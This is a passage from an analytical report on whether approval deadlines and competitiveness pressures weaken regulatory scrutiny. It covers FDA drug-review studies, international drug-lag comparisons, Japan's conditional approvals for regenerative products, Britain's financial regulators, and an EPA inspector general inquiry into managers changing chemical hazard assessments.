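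The other 226 drugs are also an odd comparison group because they include drugs that the FDA had sent back at least once. The agency counted a drug as a deadline approval only if it passed on its first attempt. Of the 23 with later problems, 19 needed two or more rounds of review. If those drugs were riskier from the start, the comparison makes deadline approvals look better than they should.

The FDA reported that neither of its gaps was statistically significant. If timing made no difference, chance would still produce a withdrawal gap this large about one time in five, and a boxed-warning gap this large about two times in five. The gaps are weak evidence of harm, but their lack of significance isn't evidence of safety, because the sample was small. If the true withdrawal rates were 5.7 and 2.7 per cent, a researcher would need roughly 700 drugs in each group to have a four-in-five chance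 of detecting the difference. The FDA's table has 314 drugs in total, from 13 years of approvals. Moving one withdrawn drug from the group with the higher rate to the other would cut the ratio of the two rates from 2.1 to 1.5.

### The larger study and the reply

In 2012, Carpenter and three other colleagues returned to the question with 337 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007. They adjusted for the year of submission, for priority status, for how many drugs already treated the same disease, for the company's past approvals and for the disease itself. They found these differences for drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline:

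- The odds of a new boxed warning were 3.3 times as high, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.2 to 8.7.
- The odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high, with an interval of about 1.5 to 32.
- Safety alerts, which they could count for 247 of the drugs, were about 70 per cent more frequent.
- The odds that a company would stop selling one of the drug's dosage forms were 1.5 times as high, which could be chance.

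The intervals, calculated from the standard errors in the paper, matter more than the headline ratios. The interval for withdrawals runs from 1.5-fold to 32-fold, which is too wide to show how large the effect is. The estimate comes from a model that sorts 337 drugs into 137 diseases, and very few of those drugs were withdrawn. The paper is more persuasive about the direction of the effect. The team tried other time windows and also matched deadline drugs with similar ones from outside the window, and deadline approvals were not significantly safer in any version.

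Drugs approved near the deadline could have had more safety problems because difficult cases take longest to review, rather than because of the deadline itself. The team partly addressed this by comparing them with drugs that the FDA had approved at the same stage of review before 1992, when there was no deadline, and reported that the result held. However, the FDA became better at detecting problems after approval over those years, which weakens the comparison.

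Carpenter and colleagues also looked at how deadlines might lead to later safety problems. Late in a review, the FDA tends to settle the wording of the label, which tells doctors who should not take the drug and what to watch for. It may also take a difficult application to an advisory committee at this stage. All 26 committee meetings on new drugs that the team examined from 2008 discussed the label, only two of them briefly. A review that runs short of time at the end might therefore reach the right decision on approval but get the label wrong.

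Among drugs that the FDA approved between 1986 and 2006, those reviewed under a deadline were significantly less likely than the others to go before an advisory committee. In the years when deadlines applied, drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline also seemed less likely to have had a committee review, but the difference was significant in only one of two models. If the pattern is real, the deadline unintentionally weakened one of the safeguards on technical independence, perhaps because committee meetings take time to arrange.

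Clark Nardinelli of the FDA and two other economists, Schick and Lanthier, replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 analysis left out obvious confounding variables and contained several clear errors. When they corrected the data and added the missing variables, they found a relationship that was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

*Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), a later study by an FDA team, used an internal database of 219 drugs that companies submitted from late 1997 and launched before the end of 2009. By July 2016, 11 had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had new boxed warnings. Neither the size of the clinical trials nor the timing of approval predicted which drugs would have these problems. Priority drugs were 3.5 times as likely as others to get a new boxed warning, but this doesn't show that the six-month deadline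 was the cause. As Mezher (2017) noted in *FDA Officials*, priority drugs treat more serious illness and doctors accept more risk from them.

The team concluded that reviewers could not have foreseen these problems and so might not have been able to avoid them. The data do not support so strong a conclusion, because the study tested features that are easy to count, such as the number of patients in a trial. Those features would not include a worrying liver result that a reviewer had no time to follow up.

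The FDA's economists had a stake in defending their employer's record, and Carpenter in defending a finding he had published in a leading medical journal. After the corrections and the reply, it is still well established that decisions piled up before the deadline. The higher rate of safety problems is plausible, but the drugs in dispute are too few to prove it or show how large the difference is.

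### Evidence from other samples

A study by Downing and colleagues (2017) supports Carpenter on the main point. They followed about 220 drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells) that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted 123 safety events (withdrawals, new boxed warnings and FDA safety announcements), which affected 32 per cent of the products. According to a summary by the medical publisher BMJ, the FDA approved 52 of the products within 60 days of their deadline. Safety events were 1.9 times as frequent among these as among the rest, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 3.1.

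The estimate is smaller than Carpenter's, and much more precise because it is based on 123 events rather than a dozen or so withdrawals. The larger number of events may also explain why Downing found an association in the same year that the FDA's team, which didn't count safety announcements, found none. But the samples overlap with Carpenter's, so this is not a fully independent test.

Downing also found that products with reviews shorter than 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the rest, which is the opposite of what we would expect if speed alone were dangerous. The data fit two explanations. Reviewers may do good work quickly when an application is clean, but poor work when they run out of time on a difficult one. Or clean applications may finish early while troubled ones take all the available time, in which case approval near the deadline is a sign of a troubled application,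 not a cause of later safety problems.

The economist Mary Olson measured review speed directly in *The Risk We Bear* (2008) and found that drugs with faster reviews went on to have more reports of serious adverse reactions, including hospitalisations and deaths. This seems to contradict Downing's result for short reviews, though the two studies measured different outcomes. The number of adverse reaction reports depends on how many people take a drug and how ill they are, as well as on how dangerous it is, while a boxed warning or withdrawal requires the FDA to decide that the danger is real.

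*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) provides a cleaner test because it uses calendar deadlines, which have nothing to do with the drug. In several countries, regulators approve more drugs in December, at the end of each month and just before major national holidays, even where no quota or financial year-end gives them a reason to. Cohen and colleagues call this "desk-clearing". Drugs approved at those times have significantly more adverse effects, including life-threatening ones and deaths.

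How hard a drug is to review should have little to do with whether its review is nearly finished at Christmas, so this study is less open to the objection that hard cases take longest. It also suggests that rushing doesn't require industry money, because nobody pays a regulator to finish before a holiday. But the study doesn't fully separate the effect of the holiday from that of the official deadline, because a drug application filed in December under a 12-month deadline is due for a decision the following December.

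More recent research has mostly examined other questions. A study covered by the trade journal AJMC found that 23 per cent of 560 products the FDA approved between 2001 and 2019 later had a safety withdrawal, a stronger boxed warning or a safety communication. It tested whether the first such action came sooner because of a 2007 drug safety law, and found no significant change. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2026) reports a far higher figure, 36 of 52, for cancer drugs approved through a route that accepts early signs of benefit.

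Most of the difference comes from what each study counted. The 2026 paper included ordinary additions to the warnings section of a label, which 33 of the 52 drugs received. Boxed warnings, safety communications and withdrawals affected at most 12 drugs, which is also 23 per cent. Neither study tests the effect of a deadline, but together they show that changing the definition of a safety problem can triple the measured rate.

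### Staff, deadlines and the overall balance

None of this settles whether the 1992 law made drugs less safe overall. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (Begosh, Goldsmith, Nardinelli and colleagues, 2006) compared drugs from before and after the law and found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings. Pink Sheet's *FDA Drug Withdrawal Rate In Post-User Fee Era Higher Than Pre-PDUFA* reported in 2004, using FDA figures, that the rate of safety withdrawals was slightly higher than before the law.

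Such comparisons could easily miss a real effect. Only 28 per cent of the approvals in the FDA's table came just before a deadline. If the deadline doubled the risk of withdrawal for those drugs and did not change it for the others, the overall withdrawal rate would rise from 2.7 to about 3.5 per cent. A sample of a few hundred drugs would be too small to detect that increase.

Before-and-after comparisons also combine two changes that probably pull in opposite directions. The same law introduced deadlines and the money to hire reviewers, and the staff of the FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. More reviewers may find more problems, but a deadline can cut their scrutiny short. Because the comparisons measure only the combined effect, a result near zero could mean that neither change had any effect or that better staffing offset the harm from rushing.

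Comparing drugs within the deadline years avoids much of this. The FDA had the same budget and staff for two drugs it reviewed in the same year, so hiring can't easily explain why the one approved in the last two months before the deadline had more safety problems. But the comparison measures only the harm from approving drugs close to the deadline and leaves out what patients gained from faster reviews overall.

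Philipson and colleagues (2008) compared the benefits and harms of faster drug review in a study first released as the working paper *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*. They estimated that quicker access to drugs under the user fee laws was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper bound for the harm was 56,000 years of life lost, based on drugs that companies submitted in the first two periods of the law and later withdrew for safety reasons. By these estimates, the law did much more good than harm.

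The margin between benefit and harm is narrower when only patients' gains are counted. The study estimated the total gain at $14 billion to $31 billion and converted it to years of life at about $100,000 per year. Extra profit for drug companies made up $7 billion to $11 billion of that gain. The patients' share, $7 billion to $20 billion, converts to between 70,000 and 200,000 years of life. Even the low end is above the upper bound on the harm, but not by much, and the harm estimate leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with a new boxed warning.

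Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm. They also quote an AIDS activist who had campaigned for faster approval and later regretted it because it had put toxic drugs on the market without rigorous data on whether they worked. Their own estimate of the harm to patients is too rough to compare with Philipson's. They found that each safety withdrawal was associated with about 30,000 more reports of deaths among people taking the drugs, but doctors and companies report only a fraction of adverse reactions and often can't tell whether the drug was to blame.

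Even a clear net gain would not show that the deadlines caused it. Review times closely followed staff numbers in Carpenter's earlier study, so hiring alone might have produced much of the speedup. No country has tested this by introducing fees and hiring reviewers without setting deadlines.

### From a deadline to a competitiveness argument

These studies all measure the effect of a time limit but not the effect of the argument that led to it, because the mixture of reasons behind the 1992 law was the same for every drug reviewed under it. To isolate the effect of a competitiveness argument, a researcher would need two groups of reviewers with identical deadlines, only one of which had been told that the country was losing to a rival.

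Competitiveness arguments could also loosen review without deadline pressure. Suppose a manager who worries about foreign competition accepts a weaker trial in the seventh month of a 10-month review. A deadline study would put that drug in the comparison group. If the drug later proved dangerous, it would make deadline approvals look safer by comparison. Deadline studies can therefore understate the harm if competitive pressure lowers the standard of evidence throughout the year.

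These studies also miss a cost to industry. Carpenter and colleagues studied only drugs that the FDA eventually approved, partly because the agency doesn't consistently publish data on the others. A review team that runs out of time can reject the drug, which meets the deadline, sends the work back to the company and carries much less risk to the agency's reputation than a bad approval. A government that shortens reviews to help its industry may cause some extra rejections, and nobody knows how many.

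The complaint that American drug reviews are slow had become much weaker well before the latest efforts to speed them up. In 2021 the FDA approved the large majority of new drugs by their deadlines, and most of them before any other country did. In 2024, according to Pink Sheet, median review times were still very close to the targets. Yet the priority vouchers that the agency introduced in 2025 promise decisions in one or two months. The statistics in this section come from reviews with deadlines of six to 12 months, and a limit of one or two months would take away far more of the time reviewers normally use.

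## Comparisons between countries: rival agencies and approval routes built for industry

The deadline studies compare drugs that one agency reviewed, so they can't show how a stricter or looser agency would have handled the same applications. Companies offer many of the same drugs in several countries, so researchers can compare how different agencies handled them. Critics who thought the FDA was too strict were among the first to do this in detail.

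### The drug lag

Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug in the United States unless the FDA rejected its safety evidence within 60 days. After thalidomide, Congress made companies wait for the agency's approval and show that the drug worked. William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the United States with Britain over the following years, assuming that the two countries had regulated drugs much more similarly before the change. *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) found that between 1962 and 1971 nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States.

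*Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* (Wardell, 1979) extended the comparison to March 1979 for nine areas of medicine. The ratio was still three or four to one, and of the drugs available in both countries, about twice as many had reached Britain first as had reached the United States first. The United States was the 106th country to approve the antibacterial co-trimoxazole and the 40th to get capreomycin, a tuberculosis drug that an American company had developed.

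Patients lose nothing if the missing drugs are useless or dangerous, so Wardell reviewed the medical evidence on most of the drugs and surveyed doctors in both countries, according to *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Seidman's 1977 account of the dispute. British doctors considered the drugs important, while American doctors had mostly not heard of them. Wardell concluded that the United States had "lost more than it has gained" by its caution. The FDA pointed to practolol, a heart drug that had proved toxic in Britain. Wardell accepted that it was toxic but estimated that, if used in the best way for heart attack patients, it would still save at least 10,000 American lives a year.

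Congress's investigators confirmed the lag. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1980) put the average approval time at 20 months for drugs submitted in 1975 and approved by May 1979. Approval was considerably faster in eight of the nine countries the investigators visited, all of which also required proof of safety and effectiveness. Thirteen of 14 important drugs had been available in at least one other country first.

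In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated the cost of the 1962 law. He reasoned that if doctors had been wasting money on useless new drugs before the law, demand for those drugs should have fallen over the next four years as doctors learned that they didn't work. It hardly fell, so he concluded there had been little waste for the law to prevent. He also found that demand for new drugs was lower after 1962 and that companies introduced fewer of them, and blamed the law for both. In Seidman's summary, consumers gained about $100 million a year from buying fewer ineffective drugs, but lost $300 million to $400 million from the reduced flow of drugs and information and another $50 million from weaker competition. The net loss was $250 million to $350 million a year.

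Peltzman's method relies on doctors to recognise a drug that doesn't work. At a 1973 Senate hearing, Senator Gaylord Nelson cited a drug that doctors often prescribed although most experts thought they should hardly use it. If doctors seldom learn from experience, steady demand is weak evidence that a drug works. The FDA also objected that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962, but Peltzman had allowed for this by modelling how innovation responded to growth in demand. His safety estimates were much more speculative, because nobody knew how many disasters the law had prevented.

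The FDA's main defence at the hearing was also weak. Its witness knew of no important foreign drug "known to be safe and effective" that Americans lacked. Seidman points out that this is nearly a tautology, since the FDA would normally consider a drug safe and effective only if the evidence was good enough to approve it.

Later studies cast doubt on how much patients had missed. Davis and Abraham (2013), in *The Political Economy of ‘Innovative’ Drug Regulation in the Neo-Liberal Era*, cite a review of 198 drugs that were on sale abroad but not in the United States at the end of 1976. Only 14 per cent, or about 28 drugs, offered a potential therapeutic advance, though even a few good ones could matter a great deal. They also cite a study of 34 highly valued drugs from 1970 to 1988, in which the United States ranked third of eight countries for speed and the FDA approved more of the drugs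 before Britain did than after.

Some of the lag came from poor management rather than the standard of evidence. FDA staff told Seidman that one official had been able to block heart drugs, and the agency approved no new ones between 1968 and 1972. GAO blamed vague FDA guidelines and slow feedback, but also incomplete applications from companies. The FDA could have fixed much of this without accepting weaker evidence.

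The gap now runs the other way. The consultancy CRA, in a report posted on the German drug industry association's website, counts 526 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2016 to 2025, of which 37 per cent have no approval from the European Medicines Agency. This is mainly because companies did not apply, so a count of missing drugs can reflect how attractive a market is as much as how fast its regulator works.

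### What the slower country avoided

Britain's quicker access had a price. Abraham and Davis (2005), in *A comparative analysis of drug safety withdrawals*, examined why more than twice as many new drugs left the market for safety reasons in Britain as in the United States between 1971 and 1992. They considered five explanations:

- Britain approved more drugs, so it had more to withdraw.
- Companies took their less safe drugs to Britain first.
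- British regulators were better at spotting problems after approval.
- The FDA was slow enough to learn from problems that had already appeared in Europe.
- The FDA demanded more before approval and turned unsafe drugs away.

The fourth explanation concerns time and the fifth concerns the standard of evidence. Using interviews and regulatory files previously seen only by governments and companies, Abraham and Davis concluded that the fifth mattered most. In a separate study of anti-inflammatory painkillers, they traced products that Britain approved, the FDA refused on safety grounds, and Britain later withdrew on the same grounds. These cases are stronger evidence than the totals because in each one both regulators judged the same drug.

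France and Germany withdrew even more drugs than Britain. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, counted drugs that came onto the market from 1970 and were withdrawn by the end of 1992. France had withdrawn 31, Germany 30, Britain 23 and the United States nine, BioWorld reported.

Withdrawals are an imperfect measure of a regulator's standards. *Drug safety*, a commentary on withdrawal research, objects to raw counts because it finds that withdrawals in developed countries have held at about 2 per cent of approvals since the 1960s. A country that approves more drugs will then withdraw more, even if its standards are no lower. A strict regulator may also withdraw a drug that a lax one leaves on sale.

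Both problems affect the evidence from later years. *International and temporal comparative analysis of UK and US drug safety regulation* (2020) found a large increase in American withdrawals in 1993–2004 compared with 1971–1992. In the later period, the FDA also kept more drugs on the market after Britain had withdrawn them, so the withdrawal count probably understates the change. The study concluded from case histories that FDA officials had begun to interpret signs of danger more permissively. If so, the FDA lowered its standard of evidence as it shortened review times. But that conclusion depends on judging what officials should have made of ambiguous data, and much of the research behind it comes from a small group of scholars critical of industry influence.

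### When the lag became a competitiveness argument

Wardell's first concern was patients who couldn't get a drug. By 1979 he was also warning that American companies were moving their research abroad. Up to 1969, they ran 10 per cent of the first human tests of their own new compounds in other countries, and he thought the share might since have reached 45 per cent.

Four years later, in 1983, the US National Academy of Sciences made the competitiveness argument explicitly. Davis and Abraham quote its finding of "a clear relative deterioration" in the research that the drug industry's competitive position depended on. The academy endorsed a congressional commission's proposals for faster FDA review and argued that incentives to restore the industry "to its former stature" would also improve public health.

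The FDA adopted several of those proposals in 1985 and 1987, at the urging of President Reagan's Task Force on Regulatory Relief. Companies could now submit summaries instead of a case-report form for each trial patient, except for patients who had died or dropped out. FDA managers expected this to cut six months from reviews. The agency also accepted more foreign trial data and examined the earliest human trials less closely. Reviewers therefore saw less of the underlying evidence and had to trust the company's account of it, although the legal standard did not change.

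In 1988, the FDA proposed to approve drugs for life-threatening diseases on the basis of early trials, but only conditionally, and to require companies to answer the remaining questions through further studies. The industry objected, and the final rules left these studies to voluntary agreement.

### Agencies that compete for work

European governments also rebuilt their drug agencies in these years. Davis and Abraham describe similar changes in three countries:

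| Country | New agency | Review times | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1989 | Fell from 154 working days to 67 by 1993 | Company fees paid all costs, up from about 60 per cent |
| Sweden | 1990 | Fell by more than half, 1989–1993 | Stopped publishing refusals in 1993 |
| Germany | 1994 | Halved by 1996 | "Customer-oriented" business units |

Competition from foreign agencies explains little of this. Drug companies wanted faster approval, and governments that favoured less regulation agreed with them. Britain had a backlog because applications had risen by 87 per cent in the ten years to 1986, while staff grew by 9 per cent. Even so, Britain already had the fastest approvals in the European Community in 1988. The German government dissolved its old agency after a scandal over HIV-infected blood.

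The agencies soon became rivals themselves. Under mutual recognition, a company that wants to sell a drug in several European countries chooses one national agency to assess it first, and the other countries are expected to accept the result unless they raise a serious objection. The chosen agency earns a larger fee than the others. From January 1998, companies could no longer apply separately to each country, so agencies had to compete to be chosen.

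For *Harmonising and competing for medicines regulation*, Abraham and Lewis (1999) interviewed 42 regulators and industry staff in Brussels, Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and Britain. They found that agencies were under pressure to "sell themselves" as the fastest. At least half of the regulators feared that this competition, together with common European safety standards, threatened public health. The Swedes were the most anxious, while most of the industry staff saw no danger.

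Mutual recognition has a safeguard, because agencies in other countries check the first agency's assessment. In theory, that gives a company some reason to choose an agency that other agencies respect. But some regulators told Abraham and Lewis that time pressure was undermining these checks, according to The Pharma Letter's *EU Drugs Harmonization's Threat to Safety*.

The interviews are good evidence of pressure but weak evidence of lower standards. Abraham and Lewis could not verify either the regulators' fears or the industry's confidence, because the procedures were secret. *Regulating the drugs industry transparently*, an article in the medical journal BMJ, notes that Britain withdrew almost twice as many drugs a year for safety reasons in 1993–2004 as in the previous two decades. That increase may not reflect lower standards, because Britain was also licensing more drugs (77 in 1993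 compared with 57 in 1989), and some of the withdrawn drugs would have dated from before the reforms.

### A health department with two jobs

In Britain, the Department of Health was responsible for both patients and the drug industry's prosperity. In 1999 the government set up a Pharmaceutical Industry Competitiveness Task Force with the companies. The House of Commons Health Committee's *The Influence of the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2005) concluded that the health secretary "cannot serve two masters" and that the department seemed unable to put patients first.

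The committee also found that the drug regulator, by then called the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), had failed to scrutinise companies' data adequately and was too close to the industry. It feared that the need to compete with other European regulators for applications was making a "rather lax regime" worse. These were politicians' judgements after hearing witnesses, and the committee did not measure how much the double role had contributed. The FDA had also approved the painkiller Vioxx, one of the committee's main examples, although it did not have to compete with other regulators for fees.

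The Health Committee recommended moving responsibility for the industry to the trade department. Ministers refused in the UK Government's *Government Response to the Health Committee's Report* (2005), arguing that the interests of patients and industry "are not mutually exclusive" and that splitting the roles would create "an unhelpful tension" between health and economic aims. But a safeguard of this kind is supposed to create that tension, so that two departments have to argue openly about a trade-off that a single department could settle in private.

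The same response describes more progress on publication. A new European law required national agencies to publish assessments of the drugs they approved, including summaries of the trials. Outsiders could then check at least some of the work that Abraham and Lewis had been unable to see.

### Japan's approvals with an expiry date

Japan went further and wrote a lower standard of evidence into law. Shinzo Abe's government had made regenerative medicine, which uses living cells or genes to repair the body, part of its growth strategy. Japanese scientists had discovered how to make iPS cells, which are adult cells reprogrammed so they can become almost any tissue, and the government wanted to build a domestic industry on such research. The law, which took effect in November 2014, created a faster route to market.

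Japan's health minister can approve a regenerative product for up to seven years after consulting an expert council. The legal tests set out by the country's drug review agency, the PMDA, require the product to be variable in composition, as living cells are, and "predicted" to work, without side effects so bad that they would make it worthless. A company that wants full approval must apply again within the time limit.

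This design lets reviewers record that a product will probably work without having to call it proven, so the lower bar puts less pressure on their technical independence. But the evidence could be very weak. HeartSheet, a patch of the patient's own muscle cells for a failing heart, won conditional approval in 2015 after a trial in seven patients. Stemirac, an infusion of the patient's own bone marrow cells for spinal cord injury, followed in 2018 after a trial in 13. Neither trial had a control group. Some people recover partly from a recent spinal injury without special treatment, so Stemirac's trial could not show how much of the improvement came from the cells.

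Two of the first four conditional products left the market in the summer of 2024. The first test of the time limit came in July, when a health ministry panel decided that HeartSheet should not receive full approval. Its maker, Terumo, announced the end of sales the next day (*Terumo to End Sale of HeartSheet after Panel's Thumbs-Down*, Pharma Japan, 2024). A month earlier, AnGes had withdrawn its application for full approval of Collategene, a gene therapy for poor circulation in the legs, after further data failed to confirm its earlier results.

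Expiry worked as a safeguard in that the company had to return with evidence, and the product was withdrawn when that evidence fell short. The FDA might have had a similar power if the conditional approvals it proposed in 1988 had made it into the final rules. But HeartSheet was on sale for almost nine years before its withdrawal, because the ministry can extend the time limit. *Japan's Conditional/Time-Limited Early Approval System in Regenerative Medicine* (2025) attributes the withdrawal to ineffectiveness and warns that the route risks endorsing costly, unclear treatments under national health care. Selling a product also makes it harder to test, since few patients will join a control group if they can simply get the treatment.

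The route stayed open after the two failures. The PMDA's list of approvals includes Akuugo, a stem cell implant for the brain, approved in July 2024, and Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease, approved in May 2025. On 6 March 2026, the ministry conditionally approved the world's first iPS cell treatments, according to Adnkronos' *Japan OKs World’s 1st iPS Cell Treatments* (2026). They are ReHeart, a sheet of heart muscle cells from the startup Cuorips, and Amchepry, Sumitomo Pharma's nerve cells for Parkinson's disease.

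The evidence for Amchepry was also early. *Japan Clears First iPSC Therapies for Clinical Use* (The Medicine Maker) reports that the study found no serious adverse events and that several participants' movement improved. Sumitomo plans further trials at seven hospitals and clinics, with the first transplant due between October and December 2026 and two years of follow-up (Adnkronos, *Japan OKs World’s 1st iPS Cell-Based Products*, 2026). If these trials recruit slowly, Amchepry could have the same trouble as HeartSheet.

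Tighter control has come from the people who set prices. Chuikyo, the council that advises the ministry on medical fees, agreed to look into the conditional route in May 2025, when Elevidys won approval. Headlines listed beside Pharma Japan's *Japan Panel Says No to Full Approval of HeartSheet* report what followed. In November 2025, Chuikyo backed halving the profit component in the price of conditionally approved products, and new pricing rules followed in January 2026, starting with Elevidys. In February, an industry group, FIRM, warned that the change could discourage research. Lowering the price until a product is proven to work gives the company more reason to finish its trials, without changing the reviewers' decision.

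It is uncertain whether the industry gained. The route has produced at least eight conditional approvals in twelve years and a world first in iPS cells. But nobody knows how many of these products Japanese companies would have developed without it, and Elevidys came from an American company. The clearest benefit to companies is income from public health insurance before they have shown that a treatment works. That makes the route partly a subsidy, and the government could have paid for larger trials instead.

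### Britain's financial regulators, with and without the duty

Financial regulators mostly supervise firms and write rules, and seldom review products the way the FDA does. Britain's are still a useful comparison because Parliament gave them a competitiveness duty, removed it and then restored it.

A 2000 law required the Financial Services Authority to consider the desirability of maintaining the United Kingdom's competitive position. After the 2008 banking crisis, the Treasury blamed part of the regulatory failure on excessive concern for competitiveness, which had encouraged a "light-touch" approach. Parliament dropped the duty in 2012, when it divided the authority's work between the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA).

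The Treasury's explanation is plausible but hard to test. Banks also failed in countries whose regulators had no such duty, and British ministers of both main parties had favoured light regulation anyway. The duty may have reflected that attitude more than it influenced what regulators did.

A 2023 law restored competitiveness and growth as a secondary objective, which the regulators may pursue only as far as their main objectives allow. This ranking is the safeguard, and one of the remedies researchers suggest for agencies with a double mandate. It has faced pressure from the start. Less than two years after the objective took effect, a House of Lords committee report criticised "an overly risk-averse culture" at both regulators, according to the law firm Freshfields (2025). HFW's *House of Lords report on the regulators’ secondary international competitiveness and growth* says the committee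 traced that culture to the financial crisis. City AM's *City regulators’ growth mandate ‘pointless’ without major reform* quotes the committee's call for officials to "drive cultural change throughout their organisations".

The Treasury welcomed the committee's recommendations in September 2025. By July 2026, the FCA was reporting on what it had done for growth. Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee publishes FCA and PRA correspondence* (2026) lists new rules for stock market listings and prospectuses, wider access to corporate bonds for ordinary investors, and a new kind of market for shares in private companies. Some of these changes may improve markets without adding much risk. But the committee could ask for a list of reforms within three years, while the losses from a bad reform might not appear until the next crisis.

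We can't tell what the duty itself did from one country over three periods, one of which included a global crisis. The drug comparisons are similarly limited, because they cover a handful of rich countries and the European reforms changed fees, staffing, targets and leadership at about the same time. Countries also learn from one another. The FDA could watch how a drug performed in British patients before deciding, but if every agency had tried to approve drugs first, none would have had that experience from other countries.

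## Official investigations: US chemical reviews and the Boeing 737 MAX

Official investigators can read internal emails, compare drafts and take testimony. This evidence can show what managers and reviewers told each other before a product was approved, which statistics on how often approved products go wrong cannot. Investigators can sometimes follow a finding from a reviewer's first draft to the agency's decision, and have done so at two American regulators: the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which reviews new chemicals, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs.

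### How the EPA judges a new chemical

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the EPA before it puts a new chemical on the market. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General, the agency's official watchdog, the EPA then has 90 days to decide whether the chemical presents an unreasonable risk to human health or the environment. If the chemical might present such a risk, the EPA must regulate it, for example by limiting or banning its production or use.

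Before 2016, EPA staff fully assessed about 20 per cent of the chemicals that companies submitted. That year, Congress amended the law to require a full assessment of every one, still within 90 days. The division that did the work got no extra staff or contractors. In 2023, GAO, Congress's investigators, found that the EPA met the deadline only 10 per cent of the time (Borst, 2025, *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays*).

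Drug companies must submit trial results, but a new chemical often reaches the EPA with little or no test data. The agency's assessors look for an analogue, an already tested chemical with a similar structure. They use studies of the analogue to set a "point of departure", usually the lowest dose that caused visible harm. The choice of analogue can therefore determine whether a new chemical counts as a danger to unborn children. The EPA had no written guidance on how to choose an analogue, so assessors relied partly on professional judgement.

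The company sees the EPA's tentative conclusion and can dispute it or send more information, which the division must consider whenever it arrives. An average case goes through two or three rounds of this. One witness told the inspector general that assessors finished sooner when they identified fewer hazards. A manager with a deadline therefore had a reason to prefer that they identify fewer, even without wanting to help the company, which is the conflict between goals that Biber describes.

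### The complaints and the method

In June and August 2021, the nonprofit Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) complained to the inspector general on behalf of scientists who assessed chemicals' risks to human health. The Intercept (2021), which received the first complaint, reported that the scientists accused managers of deliberately tampering with assessments and sometimes deleting hazards from them. Another Intercept article reported that managers also took turns on "hair-on-fire" duty. The scientists said that in "hair-on-fire" cases, managers stressed the companies' impatience and even hinted that a manufacturer might sue the assessor personally.

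The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation* (2024) is a set of five reports, one for each scientist who complained. Investigators interviewed staff and managers and examined emails, messages, draft assessments, performance reviews and organisation charts. The deputy director of the chemicals office, who had edited many of the disputed assessments, declined an interview.

The investigators applied a two-stage legal test. The scientist first had to show that a manager knew of the dissent and took action against them soon enough afterwards for a reasonable person to suspect a link. The EPA then had to show by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have taken the same action without the dissent. To judge this, the investigators weighed the agency's stated reasons, any signs of hostility, and its treatment of similar employees who hadn't dissented. A finding of retaliation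 therefore means that the EPA failed to meet a high standard of proof, but it doesn't prove what a manager was thinking.

### What managers changed

In one dispute, an assessor had classed a chemical as toxic to reproduction based on a study of a metabolite, a substance that the body makes from the chemical. The company wanted the EPA to use a different analogue, which laboratories had given to test animals in peanut oil. The oil belonged to the same chemical class as the analogue, so the same enzymes would have to break down both. The assessor argued that the oil could occupy the enzymes, leaving some of the analogue intact and hiding the harm its breakdown products would cause.

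In January 2020, the deputy director called the draft "disappointing" and suggested that the assessor had picked the metabolite because it gave an extremely cautious result. The company objected too. On a call in July, the office's senior science adviser told the company it was raising "valid points", and in August he said the EPA would remove the reproductive hazard. The final assessment, in February 2021, used the analogue tested in oil.

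A second report by the EPA Office of Inspector General seems to cover the same chemical from another scientist's perspective. That scientist inherited the case in March 2020, agreed with the first assessor and wrote a memorandum to the company defending the finding. Managers reversed the finding at a meeting the scientist did not attend, and removed both the reproductive and the developmental hazards. The scientist later testified to feeling pressure to agree.

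In another case, a scientist set aside studies of a new chemical because laboratories had given it to animals in a similar oil, and used data on an analogue, a similar chemical, instead. A colleague warned the scientist that the company was "ready for a fight", and the company then telephoned a senior official. The EPA Office of Inspector General found that managers eventually replaced the analogue with one of the studies the scientist had set aside.

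The managers may have been right about the chemistry. Direct data on a chemical are normally better evidence than data on a related chemical, unless the test was faulty, and the two sides disagreed about whether it was. The senior science adviser testified that he did not accept the argument about the oil. But the agency had no procedure for resolving the disagreement. Neither he nor the deputy director was in the assessors' chain of command, and neither ordered them to make changes. The two officials edited the draft, the assessors answered, and this continued until someone gave in or a manager finished the document.

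Martin Phillips, a chemist and one of the five, told ProPublica that someone deleted a report noting that a chemical caused miscarriages and birth defects in rats, and replaced it with one that omitted those effects. His allegation that a finding was suppressed is much more serious than a dispute over which study to trust.

### The treatment of cautious assessors

In risk assessment, "conservative" means leaning towards safety when the evidence is unclear. The agency's leaders used the word as a criticism. A political appointee complained that certain assessors were "slow". The deputy director wrote that they were "trying to indict every chemical" and that ignoring her approach could be insubordination. Other managers called them "piranhas" and "pot stirrers".

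The managers were also under pressure from above to clear the backlog. They described it as "intense", and one witness compared it to "pushing us like animals in a farm". Most of the pressure fell on the human health assessors, whose part of the review took the longest and left the most room for disagreement.

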